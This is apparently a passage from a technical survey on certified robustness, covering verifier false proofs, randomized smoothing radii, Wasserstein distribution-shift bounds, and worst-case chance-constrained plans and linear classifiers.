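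Ladner and colleagues report a combined count of incorrect answers and missing failing inputs. In 2026 the count was 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, one for α,β-CROWN and zero for five tools, including Vibecheck. Agate had 955, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that corrupted the failing inputs it reported. The competition can't catch every false proof. On the vision transformers, ACT reported all 200 images as safe, while no other tool could prove more than 123 safe. The benchmark leaves out images for which an attack finds a failure, so false proofs there could easily go unnoticed. In the longer term, the organizers aim to require proofs that a separate program can check.

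If at most a fraction e of the test images have false certificates, treating all of them as failures raises the upper bound by at most e, at any order and budget. One false certificate among 10,000 images therefore adds at most 0.01 percentage points, but a bug that affects one image in twenty could add up to five.

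## Image classifiers with smoothed predictions: from certified radii to shift certificates

Exact verifiers work best on small networks and on networks trained to be easy to verify. Randomized smoothing gets around this limit by changing the classifier. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) used it to certify classifiers for full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other kind of certificate could handle at the time. The method gives a certified radius r(x) for each image.

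### A vote among noisy copies

Any classifier f can serve as the base classifier. To classify an image x, we run f repeatedly on x, each time adding fresh, independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give under this noise.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5 and pixel values between 0 and 1, it moves a 224 × 224 image a Euclidean distance of about 194, while typical certified radii are around 1. A network trained only on clean images does badly on such noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on images with added noise.

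Suppose that f gives the true label on a share q of the noisy copies, with q above one half. Then no change to x shorter than

r(x) = σ Φ⁻¹(q)

can make g wrong, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a vote share of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16. The full theorem also uses the runner-up's share and gives a larger radius when several labels split the remaining votes. In practice most of those votes go to a single label, so Cohen and colleagues use the simpler formula.

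### Why a clear majority survives a small change

When x moves a distance s, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. We know only f's vote share q at x, so we look for the f with that share that loses the most votes when x moves.

The ratio of the new cloud's density to the old one's depends only on the position along the direction of the move, and it rises in that direction. The most damaging f is therefore right where this ratio is low and wrong where it is high, which makes its boundary a flat surface perpendicular to the move. (This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis tests.) The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(q) from x, and hence σΦ⁻¹(q) − s from the moved image. Whatever f is, its vote share for the true label after the move is at least

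Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − s/σ),

which stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(q).

The proof assumes nothing about f, which could be a network of any size or a program available only through queries. Nobody can prove a larger radius from q alone, because a linear classifier attains the bound. For a particular network, though, the true distance may be much larger. Cohen and colleagues construct an f on a line that is wrong only in an interval centred on x. The wrong answer gets just under half the votes at x and fewer everywhere else, so g never fails, but the certified radius at x is close to zero.

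For a neural network, q has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to compute a lower confidence bound on its share. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Each radius has at most a 0.1% chance of being too large.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on q is 0.99993, so the radius is at most 3.81σ. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card.

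### Improvements since 2019

The largest gains in accuracy have come from removing the noise before classifying. A diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, cleans each noisy copy in a single step, and an ordinary pretrained classifier then labels it. The radius formula still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together are another f. However, the denoiser makes mistakes, and the resulting images can mislead the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that leads to especially misleading images and train the classifier on those images.

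| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | Correct on clean images | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 79% | 74% | 64% | 56% |

The second row comes from only 100 images, so a 95% confidence interval for the 74% runs from about 64% to 82%. The improvement over 2019 is much too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the six-point lead over the best earlier diffusion method at radius 0.5.

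Computing time remains the main weakness, as *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also notes. Two papers from 2026 try to reduce that time by accepting a weaker guarantee. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) runs the network once and approximates how noise would spread its scores, which made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. The confidence interval covers error from sampling the approximate distribution but not error in the approximation itself, so a certified radius is valid only if the approximation doesn't overstate the vote share.

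Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certificate with a quick test calibrated on held-out images. On ImageNet at radius 0.14, smoothing with 2,000 copies per image certified 70% of predictions. The quick test used 50 copies to choose the label, then a single pass to check it, and approved 56%. They guarantee that, on average over future inputs, the test approves a flipped prediction at most 5% of the time. This may be enough for a system that can refuse doubtful inputs. However, the test gives no radius for individual images, and its 5% error rate is much higher than the 0.1% usually allowed in smoothing.

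*LipNeXt* (2026) considers even 0.1% too much for security-critical uses. It scales up networks that have a built-in Lipschitz bound, reaching billions of parameters, and certifies them without sampling.

### Turning a certified-accuracy table into a shift certificate

Papers on smoothing report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a radius above some r. Let v be the remaining share, which includes errors, abstentions and correct answers with smaller radii. If we concede all of v, the earlier bound for order p gives

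worst-case failure probability ≤ v + (ρ/r)^p,

up to a maximum of 1. At order ∞ the bound is simply v, provided ρ is less than r. With v = 0.4, r = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, it gives 60% at order 1, 44% at order 2 and 40% at order ∞.

Using every column of the table gives a lower bound. We treat each image as lying at the largest radius at which the table certifies it. This can only overstate the worst case. For Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, the published row becomes:

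| Certified at | Share of images certified | Share assigned to this radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 45%, including the 34% not certified at all |
| 0.25 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 32% | 10% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 8% |
| 1.25 | 14% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 8% |

With ρ = 0.1 and p = 1, the greedy rule counts the 45% of inputs at radius zero as failures without using any of the budget. Moving the next 12% uses 0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, and moving the 11% after that uses 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.055. The remaining 0.015 moves another 2% over a distance of 0.75, so the worst-case failure probability is at most 70%. The best bound from a single column, at r = 0.5, is 77%. The whole row gives a bound of 58% at order 2 and 45% at order ∞.

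All the columns must describe the same classifier. Headline tables often report the best model at each radius, so a single row can mix results from different classifiers. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' headline ImageNet row, the entries up to radius 1.5 come from σ = 0.5 and the larger radii from σ = 1. At order 1 and ρ = 1, the mixed row would give a worst-case failure probability of 83%. The separate rows give 100% for σ = 0.5 and 88% for σ = 1, so the 83% is not certified for either classifier.

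The separate rows also show that more noise helps only at budgets much larger than ρ = 0.1. At ρ = 0.1, the bound is 41% with σ = 0.5 and 51% with σ = 1.

Many papers also report an average certified radius. At order 1, the bound reaches 100% when ρ equals the average radius over all test images, with errors counted as zero. Hedayatnia and colleagues report an average of 1.367 for σ = 0.5, which is too large to be the average over all images. With 10,000 copies no radius exceeds 1.6, and 21% of the images have none, so that average is at most 1.26. Their figure fits an average over only the correctly classified images. In that case, multiplying it by 0.79 gives the average over all images, so the bound reaches 100% at a ρ of about 1.08. The individual radii, when available, are better to use than either summary.

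### From test images to future images

These bounds treat the test set as the nominal distribution and assume that every radius is valid. Dropping both assumptions loosens the bounds modestly.

The dual formula gives a valid bound for any λ ≥ 0. So fix λ using separate data, draw n fresh images from the same source as the test set, and certify each one. With probability at least 1 − β,

worst-case failure probability ≤ λρ^p + sample average of (1 − λr(x)^p)⁺ + √(log(1/β)/(2n)) + α.

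The square-root term is Hoeffding's bound on how far the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 can fall below the true mean. α is the chance that a given radius is too large. Such an error lowers that image's value by at most 1, so these errors lower the true mean by at most α.

With n = 10,000 and 99.9% confidence, the Hoeffding term is 1.9 percentage points, and α adds 0.1. If λ = 1/0.75 had been chosen in advance, these two terms would raise the order-1 bound for the CIFAR-10 network from 70% to 72%. Choosing λ after seeing the n radii would invalidate the confidence level, because the choice would favour values that happen to suit that sample. Testing 100 preselected values and keeping the best is valid if β/100 replaces β, which raises the Hoeffding term to 2.4 points.

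None of these terms depends on the number of pixels, because ρ covers the shift alone and an ordinary average handles the sampling.

If the test set is the nominal distribution, wrong radii are the only errors to account for. An inequality that Cohen and colleagues use for certified accuracy shows, with 99.9% confidence, that at most 0.24% of the radii are wrong among 10,000 images, 1.1% among 500 and 3.6% among 100. The bound rises by the same number of percentage points, as it does for a verifier's false certificates. Alternatively, each certificate can be made stricter by allowing its radius only a one in ten million chance of error. All 10,000 radii are then valid with 99.9% probability, and the largest possible radius falls only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ.

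None of these results comes close to certifying a failure rate of one in a million. Reducing the Hoeffding term alone to that level would require more than three trillion images. A sharper inequality helps if every sampled image has a radius large enough to contribute zero, because the true average is then at most log(1/β)/n. Reducing this bound to one in a million still takes 6.9 million images, or about 24 years of certification at 110 seconds per image, and α would also have to be below one in a million.

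### Classifying a single noisy copy

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) bounds the failure probability directly, without using certified radii. Its classifier adds noise to the image once and returns f's answer, without a vote. The answer can differ between runs, so there is no fixed failure region. Instead, each image x has a failure probability e(x), the share of its noisy copies that f gets wrong.

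For any shift with W₁(P, Q) ≤ ρ, they prove that the average of e(x) changes by at most

ψ(ρ) = 2Φ(ρ/(2σ)) − 1.

The proof compares two images a distance s apart. The distributions of their noisy copies have total variation distance ψ(s), so f's failure probabilities on the two distributions differ by at most ψ(s). If a transport plan moves images by at most ρ on average, the average failure probability changes by at most the average of ψ(s) over the plan. Because ψ is increasing and concave, that average is at most ψ(ρ).

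Noise removes the jump that kept the Lipschitz bound from applying to failures, because e(x) averages the failure indicator over noisy copies of x, and a small change in x only slightly changes the distribution of those copies. The slope of e is at most about 0.4/σ for any network. With σ = 0.5, a Wasserstein budget of 0.1 adds at most 8 percentage points to the failure rate. The bound also holds for Wasserstein distances of every higher order.

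Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) stress in the published version, *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, that the guarantee covers the whole input distribution and not just a sample. The theorem does, but the accuracy on unshifted images still has to be estimated. They estimate it from 100,000 samples, and CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images, so some images must appear repeatedly with different noise. For an accuracy near 88%, 100,000 independent images would give a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points at 99.9% confidence, and 10,000 would give about 1 point. The right margin for future images lies between the two.

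### Changes of colour and brightness

Euclidean distance between pixel values measures ordinary changes in lighting poorly. Raising every value by 0.01 moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.55 and a 224 by 224 image by 3.9, which exceeds every radius in the tables above. Kumar and colleagues therefore also measure distance by the settings of an image transformation, and add the noise to those settings.

A colour shift has three settings, one each for the red, green and blue channels. It multiplies each channel by 2 to the power of its setting, then rescales the image so that its brightest value is 1. The distance between two images is the length of the vector of settings that turns one into the other, or infinity if no settings do. Applying one shift after another is the same as adding their settings, so the same proof applies. One comparison uses noise with σ = 10. At that noise level, doubling the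 red in every image, which is a shift of length 1, can lower the accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

Some kinds of randomness make ψ zero:

- Rotating the hue by a random angle, uniform over the full circle, gives the same distribution of images whether or not somebody rotated the hue beforehand. The certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 87.9% for hue shifts of any size.
- Keeping one colour channel at random, rescaling it and setting the others to zero cancels every colour shift. This gives a certified accuracy of 87.1%, again for shifts of any size.

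For brightness and saturation they use uniform noise over a range a, which gives ψ(ρ) = ρ/a up to a maximum of 1.

A visible change of colour is much easier to certify than a change in arbitrary pixels, because the adversary can vary only one, two or three numbers. The certificates cover only these colour changes. A real change of lighting that also adds shadows or blur is at an infinite distance, so the 87.9% does not apply to it.

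### Two certificates for one network

Kumar and colleagues show their results for Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks only as curves, but the certified radii and the one-copy bound can still be compared on the same base classifier. A certified radius r implies a vote share of at least Φ(r/σ), so a table of certified accuracies also gives a lower bound on the accuracy of a single noisy copy. For the CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, that accuracy is at least 54%, so the failure probability is at most 46%. Adding ψ(0.1) = 8% gives a worst-case failure probability of at most 54% under a shift of 0.1.

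The next table does the same for other networks, with ρ = 0.1 in Euclidean distance and no allowance for sampling error or wrong radii.

| Base classifier | Majority vote, order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ | One copy, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.25 | 68.5% | 55% | 39% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 70% | 58% | 45% | 54% |
| ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 68.5% | 58% | 54% | 58% |
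| ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues, σ = 0.5 | 41% | 30% | 26% | 33% |

The one-copy classifier has the smaller bound in every row at order 1, while the majority vote does at order ∞. The vote turns small differences in vote share into definite answers, so an order-1 adversary can make some images just short of the boundary fail by moving them very slightly. With a single copy, an image that close to the boundary already fails about half the time, and a tiny move barely changes that. Part of the gap at order 1 comes from the coarse columns of the published tables, which round every radius down.

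The one-copy bound can be improved at order ∞ because the formula for the vote share after a move applies to each image separately. For the CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.5, this lowers the bound from 54% to 49%, still above the 45% for the majority vote.

Whenever the majority vote is wrong, a single copy fails at least half the time, so the vote's failure rate is at most twice the single copy's. Doubling the one-copy guarantee here gives 108%, which is not a useful bound on the vote's failure rate.

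The radii hold for g, but the program that someone would run uses a finite number of copies and abstains when the vote is close. An adversary can therefore stay within the certified radius and still make the program abstain by pushing the vote near a tie. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest certifying a margin as well. If abstentions count as failures, a program with 100 copies and their 0.1% error limit needs a vote share of about 80% to answer reliably, which shortens every radius by 0.84σ. With 10,000 copies, the required share is about 53% and the reduction is 0.08σ.

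Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 15 seconds each takes about 42 hours, while Kumar and colleagues compute their certificate in about 25 seconds. Their classifier also needs only one pass per prediction. But the certificate gives no guarantee for any particular image, and a user who submits the same picture twice may get different predictions.

Both methods lose accuracy on clean images. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifiers get 83% right with σ = 0.12, 77% with σ = 0.25, 66% with σ = 0.5 and 47% with σ = 1. On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues reach 79% with σ = 0.5 and 68% with σ = 1. For comparison, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from a larger pretrained classifier that gets 88.6% right without any noise. An undefended network may still be the worse choice. Kumar and colleagues attacked one on CIFAR-10, changing only the images that needed the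 smallest changes to make them fail, and its accuracy fell well below what they could certify for the noisy classifier at the same average distance.

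## Choosing a plan or a linear classifier to keep the worst case low

So far the system was fixed, and the task was to find its worst-case failure probability. A designer instead sets a limit on that probability and looks for the cheapest plan or the best classifier that stays within it. This is harder because every change to the design moves the failure region and so changes all the distances from inputs to it. For linear systems, these distances have a simple formula, which makes the problem manageable.

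### A limit on the worst case

Let α be the highest failure probability that the designer will accept. From the greedy rule for finite test sets, Chen and colleagues derive a test for whether a given plan meets this limit. It is the earlier condition on the nearest share of inputs, written as a sum. At order 1 and for ρ > 0, the worst-case failure probability is at most α exactly when

(sum of the αN smallest distances to failure) / N ≥ ρ.

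If αN is not a whole number, the last distance counts in proportion.

For the ten test inputs and ρ = 0.05, a limit of 40% holds because the left side is 0.06, which is more than ρ. A limit of 30% is too strict because the left side is only (0 + 0.1 + 0.2)/10 = 0.03. The two sides are equal at α = 36.7%, the worst case that the greedy rule gave.

The condition ρ > 0 matters because every system satisfies the inequality at ρ = 0, even one that fails on all its inputs.

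### From distances to an integer program

Suppose that a plan works on input x as long as a·x < b, where the vector a and the number b depend linearly on the plan. In a delivery problem, x might hold the demands of several towns and b the total stock. The distance to failure is then

d(x) = max(b − a·x, 0) / ‖a‖*.

The numerator is the slack in the safety condition. The denominator, the dual norm of a, is the most that a·x can rise when x changes by one unit of distance. The dual norm is the ordinary length of a if distance is Euclidean, and the sum of the absolute values of a's entries if distance is the largest change to any coordinate.

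To put the test into an optimization problem, the designer needs the sum of the smallest distances without knowing in advance which inputs are nearest. That sum equals the largest value, over all t, of

αNt − Σ (t − d(x_i))⁺.

For the ten inputs with α = 0.4, taking t = 0.3 gives 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6, which is the sum of the four smallest distances. After multiplication by ‖a‖*, the test asks for a number t and non-negative numbers v₁, …, v_N such that

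- αNt − (v₁ + … + v_N) ≥ ρN‖a‖*,
- max(b − a·x_i, 0) ≥ t − v_i for every input i.

The maximum in the second line is the only awkward part. It creates a choice for each input: either the slack b − a·x_i is at least t − v_i, or zero is. A switch q_i that is 0 or 1 represents the choice, with M a large constant:

b − a·x_i + Mq_i ≥ t − v_i and M(1 − q_i) ≥ t − v_i.

Setting q_i = 1 allows input i to fail and counts it as a failure. The result is a mixed-integer program with one binary variable per input. The program is linear if distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate changes or the largest of them, and it has one nonlinear constraint if distance is Euclidean.

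Chen and colleagues also cover plans that must meet several conditions at once, such as enough stock in every town, if the plan doesn't multiply the uncertain quantities. The adversary needs to break only one condition, so d(x) is the smallest of the distances from x to breaking each condition.

Checking a finished plan takes a sort and a sum, but finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard, as Xie and Ahmed proved in earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite. The solver may have to try many combinations of inputs on which to let the plan fail.

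### What the shortcuts cost

Designers often avoid the switches by using an approximation. An invented stocking problem shows how this can lead to a worse plan. A depot has ten equally likely records of daily demand. The highest is 140, the next is 80 and the others are lower. The depot fails when demand reaches the stock level. With α = 20% and ρ = 1, the two smallest distances to failure must add up to at least 10.

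The cheapest plan gives up on the record of 140, which then has distance zero, and puts the stock 10 above the next record, at 90. Two common approximations give much larger stocks:

- The conditional value-at-risk approximation sets every switch to zero, so an input that fails by 50 counts as distance −50. The stock must then satisfy (stock − 140) + (stock − 80) ≥ 10, which gives 115.
- The scenario approximation requires the plan to work on every record, which takes a stock of just over 140.

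Both plans are safe here but cost more than they need to. If the highest record were 1,000 instead of 140, the cheapest plan would still cost 90, while the approximations would give 545 and just over 1,000. Xie and Ahmed proved that both approximations can be arbitrarily bad in this way, even at zero budget. For problems in which scaling up a feasible plan keeps it feasible, they proposed solving an easier problem and scaling up its solution until it meets a looser limit α′ > α. The resulting cost is at most α′/(α′ − α) times the lowest cost. A designer who aims for 5% and accepts 10% therefore pays at most twice the lowest cost.

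Xie (2020), in *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance*, independently derived a similar mixed-integer program from the dual formula instead of the worst-case distribution. Xie writes the limit as a condition on a conditional value-at-risk, which requires the average distance to failure over the share α of inputs nearest to failure to be at least ρ/α. Unlike the approximation above, this condition is exact, because it gives failing inputs a distance of zero, not a negative one.

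That form leads to approximations from both sides. In the stocking problem, the two smallest distances must average at least 5, so the second smallest must be at least 5, and every valid plan must stock at least 85. This lower bound and the 115 from the conditional value-at-risk approximation bracket the true optimum of 90, and computing them requires no switches.

Xie also derives a formulation that doesn't need M for plans made up entirely of yes-or-no decisions. This helps because a large M weakens the solver's intermediate bounds, so the solver has to search through more combinations. For plans with several conditions, Xie lets the plan multiply the uncertain quantities, but each condition must depend on a separate set of those quantities.

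### How reliable the chosen level is

Chen and colleagues test the approach on the simplest design problem, choosing a level that a random quantity exceeds with probability α. They compare a Wasserstein ball of radius 1/√N with balls that only reweight the N recorded values, and check how often the worst-case level is at least as high as the true one.

Reweighting cannot produce a level above the highest record. All N records fall below the true level with probability (1 − α)^N, which is about 37% for α = 1% and N = 100. A designer who uses a ball of reweightings will therefore set the level too low at least that often, however large the ball. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein level is almost never too low.

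It achieves this by adding a large margin, which the comparison leaves out. An order-1 adversary can raise the top 1% of values by ρ/α = 0.1/0.01 = 10, which is ten times the entire range, so the level is reliable but useless. Cutting that margin to 0.1 would take a million records. The example shows that reweighting is too optimistic with few data, but it gives little support for a radius of 1/√N when failures must be rare.

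Part of the excess comes from letting the adversary choose values outside the possible range. Xie also allows this, and acknowledges that it can make plans too cautious. Xie suggests choosing a smaller radius by cross-validation, though this loses the coverage guarantee.

### Linear classifiers at small and large budgets

A linear classifier with two labels, y = 1 and y = −1, predicts the sign of w·x + b. Its distance to failure has the same form as a plan's:

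d(x) = max(y(w·x + b), 0) / ‖w‖*.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright study which classifier has the lowest worst-case failure probability at order 1. The answer changes with the budget.

When the budget ρ is small enough, the best classifier has the fewest errors on the training inputs and, among classifiers with equally few, the largest margin, where the margin is the distance from failure to the nearest correctly classified input. Let γ be that largest margin, and suppose the N inputs have equal weight. The adversary can add at most ρ/γ to this classifier's failure rate. If ρ < γ/N, this increase is less than 1/N, the amount one more training error would add, so any classifier with more errors has a higher worst-case failure rate. Among classifiers with the fewest errors, only the added risk ρ/(margin) differs, and the largest margin minimizes it.

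As with the formula for very small budgets, this range shrinks as the number of inputs grows.

At larger budgets, letting an awkward input fail can lower the worst-case failure probability if it moves the boundary away from many others. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that if α is the lowest worst-case failure probability that any classifier achieves, the best classifiers are exactly those with the largest average distance over the fraction α of inputs nearest to failure. This average is the conditional value-at-risk of the distances. The result follows from the test for plans. A classifier's worst-case failure probability is at most α only if α times this average is at least ρ, and at the lowest achievable α only the classifiers with the highest average pass.

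An example with ten inputs on a line shows the change. The five inputs at 0 have negative labels, and the one at 2 and the four at 10 have positive labels. The classifier predicts a positive label for any input above some threshold.

| Threshold | Errors | Share of inputs within 0.9 of failure | Worst case at ρ = 0.05 | Worst case at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 10% | 10% | 26.7% |
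| 5 | 1 | 10% | 11% | 16% |

A threshold of 1 has the largest margin of any threshold that makes no errors, and it is best for budgets up to 0.125. Above that, a threshold of 5 is best. It misclassifies the positive input at 2, but the other nine inputs are at a distance of 5 from it.

### Compared with a fixed radius

Adversarial training usually aims to minimize the share of inputs within a fixed radius of failure. In the example, minimizing this share for a radius of 0.9 gives a threshold near 1, where no input is within 0.9 of failure. An order-1 adversary with a budget of 0.3 can make 30% of the inputs fail at that threshold, compared with 16% at a threshold of 5.

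The fixed-radius aim also does not distinguish between distances beyond the radius. At a radius of 0.5, every threshold strictly between 0.5 and 1.5 gives a share of zero, although the middle one leaves the most room. Ho-Nguyen and Wright make the general point that, with a radius smaller than γ, the resulting margin depends on the training algorithm. Getting close to γ requires a radius close to γ, for which the known guarantees need more iterations. Optimizing their own aim instead gives the largest margin at any sufficiently small budget. They call this guarantee independent of the algorithm, but it assumes that some algorithm finds the best classifier, which is not easy either.

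Either threshold can be right, depending on the order of the Wasserstein distance. The share of inputs within a fixed radius of failure is the worst-case failure probability at order ∞. If no input can move more than 0.9, a threshold of 1 is the right choice. If a few inputs can move much further while most don't move, 5 is better.

### A ramp in place of the failure indicator

To train such a classifier, Ho-Nguyen and Wright start from the dual formula, which at order 1 is the smallest value over λ of λρ plus the average of (1 − λd(x))⁺. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no prediction, so they choose the scale at which ‖w‖* = λ. Then λd(x) is just max(y(w·x + b), 0), and the lowest worst case over all classifiers is the minimum over w and b of

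ρ‖w‖* + average of ramp(y(w·x + b)).

The ramp is 1 for negative values, falls linearly to 0 between zero and one, and stays at 0 above one. The same ramp gave the tightest Lipschitz bound, with λ absorbed into the weights. The first term is the usual penalty on large weights, with the transport budget as its strength. The distance cutoff is 1/‖w‖*. For the threshold of 5, w = 0.2 and b = −1 give 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.16, the worst case in the table.

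Support vector machines, a classic kind of linear classifier, use the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). It equals the ramp loss on correctly classified inputs but keeps growing as errors get larger. A misclassified input with y(w·x + b) = −5 adds 6 to the total hinge loss but only 1 to the total ramp loss.

The hinge loss is convex, so a descent method can find its global minimum. The ramp loss is not convex, and solving it exactly again needs one binary variable per input, which limits the size of the training set. Ho-Nguyen and Wright instead smooth the ramp's corners, replace the penalty with a squared one, and apply ordinary gradient methods. These methods could in principle stop at a poor local minimum.

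### Experiments with wrong labels

To see how often that happens, they generated inputs from two normal distributions and a Laplace distribution, labelled them by the sign of the first coordinate, and started the optimization from 20 random points. They repeated this on ten data sets for each setting. They began with 100 training inputs and doubled the number until all 20 starts ended at the same classifier in each data set. The table gives the number of training inputs required.

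| Distribution | 5 coordinates | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, equal variances | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Normal, unequal variances | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Laplace | 1,600 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 12,800 |

The requirement grows roughly in proportion to the number of coordinates, which is encouraging. A theorem supports part of the finding. If the inputs have a continuous distribution that is the same in every direction, and a boundary through the origin determines the labels, then gradient descent can settle only at the true boundary. The theorem applies to the full distribution and to classifiers with b = 0, and real data rarely have the symmetry it assumes.

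In the other experiment, Ho-Nguyen and Wright corrupted some of the labels in a training set of 10,000 inputs with ten coordinates each. They picked 10%, 20% or 30% of the inputs at random and changed the positive labels among them to negative, so about 5%, 10% or 15% of all labels were wrong. They also moved those inputs further from the boundary, for example by changing a first coordinate of 3 to 7. They then trained one classifier with the ramp loss and one with the hinge loss, and tested both on 100,000 clean inputs. They repeated the whole procedure 20 times.

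As the share of wrong labels rose, the hinge classifier's test error climbed steeply, while the ramp classifier's was much more stable. The average distance to failure over the test inputs nearest to failure was at least as high for the ramp classifier, whatever fraction of the inputs was included, and its lead grew with the number of wrong labels. By the test for plans, the curves of this average against the fraction included determine the order-1 worst case at every budget, so on the averaged curves the ramp classifier's worst case was never higher than the hinge classifier's.

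The penalty's strength sets the budget only indirectly. For clean inputs from the first normal distribution, whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 3.2, the strength used corresponds to a ρ of about 0.11 and a cutoff of about 0.93. Even the true boundary then has a worst-case failure probability of about 23%, because many inputs lie near it.

The result on wrong labels is convincing, but it isn't evidence for the Wasserstein guarantee. Changing a label has infinite transport cost, so no ball of finite radius around the clean data contains the corrupted data. The ramp loss is less affected by wrong labels because it caps the loss on each error, which helps most with outliers far on the wrong side. The experiments also compare the ramp loss only with the hinge loss, not with the main alternative, training for a fixed radius.

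### Why deep networks are harder

Both methods need a formula for d(x) that an optimizer can use while it varies the design. In a linear classifier, a single number, ‖w‖*, converts every input's score into a distance. In a deep network, the conversion differs from input to input, and finding it exactly is NP-hard in general. Tjeng and colleagues needed 3.5 seconds per image to check one radius on a small MNIST network. At that rate, checking the 60,000 training images once would take 58 hours, and the checks would have to be repeated after each update to the weights.

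The integer program also fails because training makes its constraints nonlinear. Verifiers can write a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program because the weights are fixed and only the input varies. In training the weights vary too, and each layer's output is multiplied by the next layer's weights, so the constraints contain products of unknowns even when the on/off state of every unit is fixed.

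A designer could train on a bound instead of the distance itself, but both kinds of bound have problems. Attack distances give a lower bound on the worst case, and training can reduce that bound by making failures harder to find without moving them farther away. Certified radii give an upper bound, so a designer could put g(x)/K, the score margin divided by its Lipschitz constant, into the ramp and train on that. Any reduction in this bound would improve the guarantee on the training set. But if K is loose, training may select networks whose K happens to be accurate over more robust ones.

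The ramp is also flat on misclassified inputs, so its gradient there is zero. An untrained network with 1,000 labels gets almost every image wrong, so it would learn almost nothing. Training would have to start with another loss, such as cross-entropy, and switch to the ramp later.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright suggest extending their method to curved boundaries with kernels, which apply a linear classifier to transformed inputs. The same idea would work for the last layer of a network whose earlier layers are fixed. Distances between transformed inputs have a formula, and if the transformation has Lipschitz constant K, a distance of D between transformed inputs guarantees a distance of at least D/K between the original inputs. The designer can then choose the last layer by the methods above, but the fixed layers determine K, and a larger K gives a weaker guarantee.
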